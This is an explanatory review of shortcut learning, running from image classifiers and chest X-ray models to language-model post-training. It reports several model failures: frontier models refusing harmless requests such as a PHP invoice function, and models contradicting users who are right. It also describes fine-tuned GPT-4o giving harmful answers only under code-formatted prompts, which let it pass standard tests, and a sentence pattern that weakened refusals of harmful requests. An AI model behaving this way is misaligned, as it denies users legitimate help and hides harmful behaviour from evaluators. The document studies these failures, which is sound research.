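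Researchers often call a model that relies on such cues a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching the questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he couldn't.

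Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Its training data came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. To find out what the classifier used, the researchers gave each pixel p a relevance score R_p, such that the scores add up to the model's output f(x) for the picture x:

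Σ R_p = f(x)

In tagged horse pictures, the tag in the lower left corner had the highest scores. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

This classifier was of an older type. The researchers also fine-tuned a pretrained neural network on the same photographs. It relied on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag barely changed its output. But the network had learned to use padding as a cue for aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' software filled in the borders of the others, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's predictions. The researchers missed this when they looked through the relevance maps by hand, and found it only when a program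 grouped the maps by similarity.

### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Zech and colleagues took networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned them to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

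A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same mix. But its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones, about the same as for networks trained on each source separately (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the data had hardly improved the network's ability to tell sick from healthy patients within a hospital, and much of the higher score came from telling the hospitals apart.

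Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data for a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient without using the image. Because the rule gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of the share of positive cases that come from Mount Sinai (about 91%) and the share of negative cases that come from NIH (about 80%), which is roughly 0.86.

A network trained to identify the source hospital was also right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. In a sample of NIH X-rays, the network could also identify the hospital from nearly three quarters of the individual image regions, so cropping out the token would not have hidden the source. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those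 taken in the emergency department, which used a different manufacturer's scanners.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the shortcut, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. The overall rate was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from these hospitals | AUC on X-rays from Indiana |
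|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network appeared to perform better on familiar sources when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the estimates in the last column are imprecise. The drop between the two columns was still statistically significant for all four unequal sets, while the balanced set had almost no drop.

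Early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) observed that many developers had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, which left no minority examples. They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 NIH images. Models trained on it did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

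DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the models used the left–right markers by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect, so the markers themselves mattered. The models probably also used some real signs of disease, since a program trained to make negative images look positive changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders.

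Models also did much worse on the other dataset even when their positive and negative training X-rays came from the same part of Spain. The positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, at different times. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut if the cue works there too. In both of their datasets, for example, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images.

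More careful curation can remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets with networks designed to detect particular cues. It found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other cues, such as markers or the patient's position.

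### Compression and camera traces in scraped images

Images scraped from the web contain cues that people usually can't see. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint patterns in the pixels. Suppose a developer trains a detector of AI-generated images. The real photographs come from the web and are JPEGs in many sizes, while the generated images are uncompressed and all the same size. The detector can score well by using compression or size alone. If it relies on compression, it will misclassify a generated image as real once someone posts it on a website that compresses uploads.

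*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt et al., 2024) reports biases of this kind, and *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) cites it as evidence that differences in compression can make test results misleading.

Ramos and colleagues studied 47 visual encoders, pretrained networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output, so the classifier can use any trace of the file that remains in those numbers. The encoders most sensitive to these traces were those trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. Using the output of the best of them, a simple classifier could identify with more than 80% accuracy which of six JPEG settings the researchers had used, compared with 17% for guessing.

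The encoders also preserved traces of the camera. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each picture so that the subject of the photograph wouldn't reveal which camera took it. A classifier still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

These traces can affect how well an encoder performs the tasks it is used for. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used the encoders to search for the match to each query photo, meaning the other photo of the same object or scene. Some encoders found the match almost every time when the other photos in the search came from the same type of camera as the match. When those photos came from the same type of camera as the query photo, the success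 rate could fall below 85%, because the encoder treated photos of different things taken with similar cameras as more alike than the two photos of one object.

The 2025 experiments could not establish why encoders preserve these traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders preserve them because the traces correlate with the subject of the picture. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each category in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They then varied the share of each category's pictures compressed with its assigned setting, and compressed each of the remaining pictures with a random setting.

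As this share rose, the networks became more sensitive to compression. With strong correlations, they also became less accurate on ordinary pictures but more accurate on test pictures with the same artificial pattern. Their output also revealed more about resizing and the camera's manufacturer, although the researchers had added no correlation with either. Learning one collection cue therefore seems to make a network more sensitive to other low-level traces.

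Similar correlations occur naturally, though they can be weak. The association between JPEG settings and categories, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1, was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to such traces, but the two versions also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

In LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million LAION pictures in which camera settings predicted the subject to different degrees. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by the type of camera. LAION also has visible cues, such as watermarks on many pictures of cardboard boxes.

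Sensitivity to these traces can be useful. The ImageNet networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were noticeably better at detecting generated images than the network trained on the original data. In forensic work, a detector may be meant to learn traces of how a file was made, but it still fails if the traces it has learned come from the dataset's preparation rather than the image generator.

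### Recognising the dataset of origin

Developers can look for unknown collection cues by training a classifier to predict which dataset an example came from. Ramos and colleagues note that earlier researchers did this for images with accuracy well above chance. The same test works in principle for web text, because each corpus has its own filters and text-extraction program. Traces such as menu fragments, unusual line breaks or missing punctuation could distinguish passages from different corpora even when they cover the same topic. Classifiers have already used similar traces, such as habits of wording, to identify individual annotators and the teacher models behind distilled answers.

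A recognisable source creates a spurious correlation only if the labels also differ between sources. If half the passages in each corpus have the label "high quality", knowing the corpus doesn't help to predict the label, however easy the corpora are to tell apart. The balanced X-ray experiment fits this, since the hospitals' images still differed but performance held up in Indiana. A developer who merges datasets needs to check both how recognisable each source is and how the labels are distributed across sources.

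### Metadata that marks the right answer

Data pipelines can also attach metadata to examples, such as a reward model's score or a quality rating. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, examined what happens when this metadata stays visible during fine-tuning and predicts the right answer. They fine-tuned three open language models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 8,000 correctly labeled multiple-choice questions that test common sense. The correct option was always marked "(Reward: 5)" and the others "(Reward: 0)".

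When the researchers moved the higher reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. When tested without notes, models trained with them answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly on average, only 2 to 8 percentage points below models trained without notes. A test without notes would therefore have given little sign of the shortcut.

Control models fine-tuned on the same questions without notes chose the marked wrong option only 12% to 16% of the time in the main comparison, and up to 32% in other runs. Replacing the word "Reward" with "Temperature" or the invented word "Florp" in training produced the same effect. The shortcut also carried over to other kinds of notes. A Qwen3 model trained on reward notes followed a misleading quality label 80% of the time and a misleading star rating 91% of the time.

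On a set of science questions, Qwen3 followed a misleading note 5.3% of the time if the note had marked the correct option in half the training examples, and 94.6% of the time if it had always done so. On maths questions, the warning sign was low accuracy without notes, which was between 32% and 41% after training with a note that was always right and between 81% and 87% after training with one that was right half the time. Jia and Wu could not explain why accuracy fell so much more on maths than on the other questions.

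Even a few annotated examples had an effect. When about 60 of 6,000 training questions carried notes, accuracy with a misleading note was 47.8% for Gemma and 49.6% for Qwen3, compared with 81.5% and 66.8% for models trained without any notes. These were single runs with different numbers of test questions, so the sizes of the drops are approximate. Telling the models to ignore the notes hardly helped, though Jia and Wu tried only one wording.

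They also trained Qwen3 with DPO. Here they measured which option letter the model scored highest as its next token, because its written answers were cut off before it reached a conclusion. When given a misleading note, the model scored the marked wrong option highest 62% and 81% of the time at two settings of the training penalty, compared with 99% after SFT.

Fine-tuning may not have created the whole effect. A Qwen3 control model trained only on general instructions, without notes, still followed misleading notes 59.7% of the time. The model may already have tended to trust such notes, and training on questions without notes may have suppressed the tendency. The experiment shows that correct labels don't prevent this shortcut, but the notes were artificial, and Jia and Wu did not measure how often real pipelines leave comparable metadata in view.

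### When the source really is informative

Some sources deserve more trust than others. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to judge whether claims in the news are true, and each article names its publisher. If 95% of one publisher's claims are true and only 60% of another's are, the publisher's name is evidence, and a careful reader would use it when the text alone isn't enough to judge a claim.

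How much weight should the source get? Suppose a model that reads only the content picks the right answer with probability a, while the source points to it with probability p. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, then when they disagree, the odds that the source is right and the content-based answer wrong are

[p / (1 − p)] / [a / (1 − a)]

The model should therefore follow the source only if p is greater than a. Jia and Wu's maths results roughly fit this rule. After training with notes that were right half the time, the models could solve 81% to 87% of the problems without a note. They began to follow misleading notes about half the time once the notes were right in 88% to 94% of training cases. The comparison is only suggestive, but it means that some reliance on a very reliable cue can be reasonable.

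A model's weights reflect how reliable a source was during training, even if its reliability later changes. In another test, Jia and Wu placed the higher reward on a random option, so it no longer indicated the correct answer. Models trained on perfectly reliable notes still chose that option at least 99% of the time, and their accuracy fell to between 22% and 26%. Similarly, a news model could keep relying on a publisher after new owners had dismissed its fact-checkers.

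A publisher's overall record also can't show which of its articles are wrong, just as Mount Sinai's overall pneumonia rate couldn't separate its sick patients from its healthy ones. And if the model has learned to recognise the publisher by its page layout or logo, anyone who copies these can make the model treat their articles as the publisher's, just as adding the tag from horse photos to a picture of a Ferrari made a classifier label it a horse.

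Developers who want to use a publisher's reliability can remove the accidental marks and add an estimate of that reliability, as with medical base rates, which they can update after the model has assessed the content. They should also test the model on false claims from trusted publishers and true claims from unreliable ones. These examples may be rare in the training data, but they are the cases where readers most need the model to assess the claim itself.

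## Behaviours tied to the format of their training examples

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It gave the right sum, but something about the question made it contradict the user. Murray and colleagues attribute such failures to chunky post-training. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing harmful requests or correcting false claims. The prompts in a chunk often share a format or vocabulary. A model can then learn to produce the chunk's behaviour whenever a prompt resembles those in the chunk, even if the behaviour doesn't fit the request.

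The X-ray networks that recognised the hospital did something similar. But a fine-tuning dataset often predicts behaviour more strongly than the hospital predicted pneumonia, because a dataset built to teach refusals may contain almost nothing but refusals.

The trigger can be very hard to identify. Murray and colleagues gave Haiku about 60 rewordings of the question of whether 2+5=7, each 20 times. It answered "no" every time to more than half of them and never to about a quarter. "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" always got a "no", while "Is it true that 2+5=7?" never did. Putting brackets around 2+5 also removed the error. The researchers found no clear pattern, and they could not look for the cause in Anthropic's training data, which is not public. Chunky post-training is therefore a plausible explanation for Haiku's errors, but there is no direct evidence for it. Direct evidence of chunky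 post-training comes from Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers at the research institute Ai2 published all its training data.

### How SURF finds misplaced behaviours

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) is a program that searches for prompts on which a model behaves inappropriately. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models. The search runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a rubric that describes the behaviour and when it is out of place, such as contradicting a user who is right.
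2. SURF draws up to five attributes at random from a long list. An attribute is a short description of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model had compiled the list from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data.
3. Another language model writes a prompt that has all the drawn attributes. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
4. The model under test answers them, and an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
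5. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and gives each attribute a weight, the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it.
6. The next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

If s_j is the score of kept prompt j, the weight of attribute a is

w(a) = Σ s_j, over the kept prompts that have a

Suppose "asks to confirm a fact" appears in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80, and "mentions a city" appears in one with a score of 85. The attributes' weights are 170 and 85, so the next round draws the first twice as often. The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Because each search tends to settle on one kind of prompt, the researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel.

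SURF found some odd responses from Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine request for a PHP function, apparently because it contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". Claude Opus 4.5 treated a worried message about a child locked in a room as a riddle and answered that the child was a donkey.

### What the results for frontier models measure

For each model and behaviour, Murray and colleagues took the 75 prompts that the search ended with and counted the answers that violated the rubric:

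| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
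| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |

The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that SURF found 75 harmless prompts that the model refused, not that the model often refuses harmless requests. A good search could fill its list with such prompts even if only one ordinary prompt in 100,000 led to a refusal. None of these percentages measures how often users meet these failures. Estimating that would require grading answers to a random sample of real conversations.

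A low figure could also mean either that the model rarely makes the mistake or that the search covered the wrong places. The attributes came from Tülu 3's data, which may have made Tülu 3's faults easier to find than those of the other models. The table shows that every model tested had some misplaced behaviours. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

The failures are repeatable. The researchers reworded the 45 best prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. Except in the maths searches, the failure usually recurred in tens of percent of the answers, and rewording lowered the rate only a little. These tests used no system prompt, and when the researchers added the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer but didn't disappear.

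### How TURF traces a behaviour to the training data

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) starts from a bad answer and looks for the training examples behind it, so it needs access to the training data. A language model first writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training answer. A second model converts each attribute into a list of numbers, so that attributes with similar meanings get similar numbers. TURF then groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, which puts "informal tone" and "casual register" together.

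For example, a model asked to explain mergesort, a method of sorting lists, in at most ten words and without code wrote a long answer full of code. TURF handles such a case in four steps:

1. One AI judge describes the answer in ten attributes without seeing the rubric. Another judge, which does see it, picks the three attributes most responsible for the violation. With a single judge, the descriptions tended to repeat the rubric, as in "didn't follow instructions".
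2. For each of the three, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that belong to those answers and counts how many fall into each cluster.
4. It compares these counts for the attributes of the failing prompt. The attribute with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In the mergesort case, the cluster for prompts that mention a programming concept had 847 hits out of 1,000, while the cluster for prompts in Korean had 3.

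The method doesn't adjust its counts for how common each attribute is in the whole dataset. If 30% of all training prompts were polite, politeness would get about 300 hits even for a behaviour unrelated to it. A high count is therefore a good lead, but confirming that the attribute causes the behaviour requires an experiment.

### Cases from Tülu 3

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code for language tasks when the prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF traced this to coding datasets with unusually elaborate prompts (831 hits out of 1,000). For instance, "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses come from one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca.

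Even a tiny chunk can have this effect. Only 220 of about 940,000 SFT prompts taught the model that Ai2 had made it, yet the model sometimes said that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. TURF gave 212 hits to questions about who created an AI model, close to the maximum for a chunk that small. A rare pattern can presumably have this much influence because almost nothing else in the data answers such questions differently.

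In two cases, Murray and colleagues changed only the format of test questions and measured the effect on accuracy. One concerned NuminaMath, a maths dataset that makes up 6.8% of the SFT data. LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, appears in 23% of its prompts but in only 0.07% of those in the other maths sets. Sympy, a Python library for algebra, is used in 65% of its answers. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it has to invent the program's output. When the researchers added LaTeX markup to problems from another maths dataset without changing the maths, the model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

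The other case involved data-extraction tasks, whose prompts contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and ask for a brief answer such as "YES" or "No". The researchers rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in this style but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word without any working, and its performance fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed little on the same questions, so the new format had not simply made them harder. A benchmark score can therefore depend on whether the questions are formatted like one of the model's training sets.

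A keyword search could find simpler causes. Several training examples refused to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 then refused harmless questions about that phone. Other examples were bad data, such as one that answered a question about how to interest a child in reading with a short story. The finished model sometimes answered simple questions with fiction too.

### Removing and balancing examples

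Retraining provides the strongest evidence that the training data cause these behaviours. The CoCoNot dataset contains about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model push back against users when appropriate. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct answer is that he did not. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because it had learned to reject questions of this form.

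Murray and colleagues trained versions of the model on different numbers of these false invention questions and of added, correctly answered questions about real inventions. Removing false questions and adding true ones both reduced the rejection of true facts, and every version still rejected false inventions, as intended, more than 90% of the time. Leaving out CoCoNot also reduced wrong rejections, which suggests that its examples of pushing back on other subjects had made the model more likely to contradict users in general.

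A second experiment used the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 learned from its maths data. The phrase appears in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93% of answers to maths prompts with two numbered parts. When the researchers deleted it from the training answers, the model never produced it, so it did not come from pretraining. When they mixed answers with and without the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the mixture. The model had learned roughly how often the phrase appears with the format, which is what the next-token loss rewards.

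These experiments covered only SFT, but Tülu 3 also went through both preference fine-tuning with DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. To follow a behaviour through these stages, the researchers added the suspected cue to otherwise neutral prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour occurred. For example, when asked how many planets there are, Tülu 3 gave just the number in Malay but also listed the planets in English.

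The behaviours generally persisted through the later stages, though some became stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no way to predict which. Even reinforcement learning on maths problems, which rewards correct answers, did not remove the invented sympy results. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights shared SFT data, and all showed the three behaviours tested, though the smallest did so most consistently.

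Earlier text in the conversation had a more reliable effect. Placing any example exchanges before an invention question made Tülu 3 less likely to reject a true fact, even when the examples were ten rejections. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the format only as the opening of a conversation, so anything before it made the prompt look less like the training data. A developer who tests only long conversations could miss this behaviour.

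### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

The cue can also be grammatical. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech that recur in training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about geography usually have this form, a model may use it to decide what kind of answer to give. In the paper's most extreme example, a model answered "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France".

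To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as a work's genre or a place's country, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts with altered wording, using either the usual pattern for that type of fact or a pattern from another subject. The accuracies below are for the version with 7 billion weights, and the Paris questions illustrate each change:

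| Wording | Illustration | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 90% | 49% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 75% | 63% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, so the model relied little on those words. Random words usually prevented the expected answer, though, so the "clouded" example is not typical.

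The drop in the last column is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences that state only that two things are related. If a sentence says that a person is associated with something, the pattern may be the only clue to whether the answer should be the person's religion or native language. A model that relies on the pattern there is using the best information it has.

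Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FLAN, a collection of instructions built from fixed templates. On sentiment classification with synonyms, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% with templates they counted as familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both. However, they counted a template as familiar for an example if the model had already answered that example correctly with it, which alone would produce a gap in any model that answers inconsistently. Several scores are also multiples of a sixth or an eighth, so some groups were probably very small. They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on FLAN.

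The same dependence can affect safety. In one OLMo 2 model, adding a sentence pattern from an unrelated reasoning dataset made it refuse harmful requests less often.

### Training under one tag

If a model already behaves differently under different formats, further training on one format can make it worse on another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which this happens completely. They put the tag "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice science questions, using the same questions for both tags.

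The researchers first used SFT to teach a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to respond as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, while Bob does the opposite. The training set had equal numbers of Alice and Bob answers, so afterwards the model began its reply as each about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with tag A only and rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under tag A, close to the original model's 65%, but fell from 40% to zero under tag B.

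A simple model explains why. Let w be the probability of responding as Alice, and suppose either character gets 60% of questions right when it answers. Then

accuracy under A = 0.6 × w

accuracy under B = 0.6 × (1 − w)

With w = 0.5, both accuracies are 30%. Only Alice earns a reward under tag A, so training raises w towards 1, which brings the accuracies to 60% and 0%. Barzdukas and colleagues prove more generally that if a model mixes several fixed ways of responding and training changes only their probabilities, every way that earns less than the best one eventually disappears.

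The results fit the prediction well. In preliminary runs that sampled answers from the model's probabilities, accuracy under tag A doubled from 30% to 60%. The main runs always took the most likely answer, which exaggerates small initial differences between Alice and Bob. This probably explains why accuracy in those runs started at 40%.

Training under tag B had the same effect with the tags swapped. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and it also appeared in a version of the experiment without tags, in which the two groups of questions came from different benchmarks. In another version, which used years as tags, the model learned to answer questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 as training reached each year, but its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

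The experiment shows that reward on one format can select a behaviour that fails on another, even when the model can do both. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately taught the model to refuse under certain tags. In ordinary post-training, the separate chunks would have to create such conditional behaviours by accident. The Tülu 3 results make that plausible, but nobody has shown a drop to zero arising this way.

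### Behaviours that stay with a format and behaviours that spread

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more worrying behaviour that depended on format. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it general questions unrelated to code. Earlier work had shown that training on insecure code alone can make a model give harmful answers to such questions. The models trained on mixtures gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%.

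Models fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations could also pass the standard test and still give harmful answers to prompts with code-related cues. The helpful conversations had presumably taught the models how to behave in ordinary conversation without covering prompts that look like code. A developer who tests only ordinary questions would conclude that the problem was gone. Format can also influence how strongly a model learns such behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a large effect from changing the format of the training prompts but not their content.

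Other behaviours spread beyond the chunk of training data that taught them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to training for "Nerdy", an optional personality. A reward meant to encourage a playful style had given higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which works out at nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere.

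The reward applied only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A reward tied to one prompt doesn't teach a model to avoid the rewarded habit under other prompts. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself, because later models trained on answers that earlier ones had written. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

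### Is this ordinary shortcut learning?

Many of Murray and colleagues' examples of chunky post-training fit classical shortcut learning, although they argue that the two are distinct because post-training data rarely show where a behaviour should stop. These examples have clear right answers: Franklin did invent the lightning rod, 5+8 is 13, and Ai2 did not make Claude. In the invention questions, the intended feature is whether the premise is true, the cue is the form of the question, and the original chunk had no minority examples, which would have been questions about true inventions. Classical shortcut learning also includes cases where the data leave the boundary open, such as Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, which did not show whether shape or location mattered. Adding questions about true inventions fixed the problem in Murray and colleagues' case, just as adding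 stars in new places would in the other.

The argument is stronger when developers haven't decided what the model should do. When a user asked for help with code and mentioned personal distress in the comments, Gemini 3 addressed only the code, and people could reasonably disagree about how much of the answer should address the distress. Similarly, a short answer in Malay may suit some users better than a long one. In such cases, there is no agreed label for a minority example, so worst-group accuracy is undefined until someone decides what counts as correct.

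The mechanism therefore looks like ordinary shortcut learning in both kinds of case, but the correction differs. A developer can look for missing counter-examples and add them when the right answer is clear, but has to choose a policy first when it isn't. The two kinds of case can also be hard to tell apart in advance, because the pattern may not stand out to someone reading the data.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can foresee such effects. Machine-learning researchers looked at examples from 64 datasets and tried to predict a behaviour that each dataset would cause, unrelated to the dataset's topic. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a frontier language model was right in 86%. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so ordinary data may be easier to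 judge. But Ye and colleagues also cite a case from a real product, Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

When fine-tuning examples leave it unclear where a behaviour should apply, information from elsewhere can settle the question. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the intended rules of behaviour before fine-tuning them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning data could adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents described. This suggests that the examples alone had not determined what the models would learn. Developers can also use such documents to state where a behaviour should apply without writing an example for every case, though they still have to decide where that is.

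## Which cue a model picks when several predict the label

When several features predict the label, the training examples alone may not determine which one a model will use. The choice also depends on how easily the model can extract each feature from its input (availability), not just on how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data (predictivity). For example, a model can rely on a watermark that is slightly less predictive than the intended feature if the watermark is easier to detect.

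### When an easier feature beats a more reliable one

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial datasets in which predictivity and availability can vary separately. Each example started as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and the sign of each number predicted the label. The researchers multiplied each number by its own amplification factor and spread the results over 100 inputs. A larger factor makes a feature vary more in the input but adds no information about the label.

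The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more amplified, the networks relied more on the shortcut. When the shortcut agreed with the label only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplification, they still gave it more weight than the best possible classifier, which also gives a correlated shortcut some weight. This bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in purely linear ones.

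Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer of a common nonlinear type. It is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is a number that grows with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% gives μ ≈ 1.28, and 85% gives μ ≈ 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore takes over once its amplification is about 24% higher. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

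Experiments with photographs gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each made the network more accurate on these pictures.

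Outside such experiments, a shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in a trained network and found that it rose with this correlation.

### A strength score for each feature

Researchers can measure which feature of ordinary text a language model learns to use, even though nobody sets an amplification factor for those features. The 2026 experiment in which a model learned to separate Spanish from English instead of code from prose was one of 1,326 such tests. The researchers chose 37 features, including language, emotional tone, jargon and lying, and had a language model write most of the passages.

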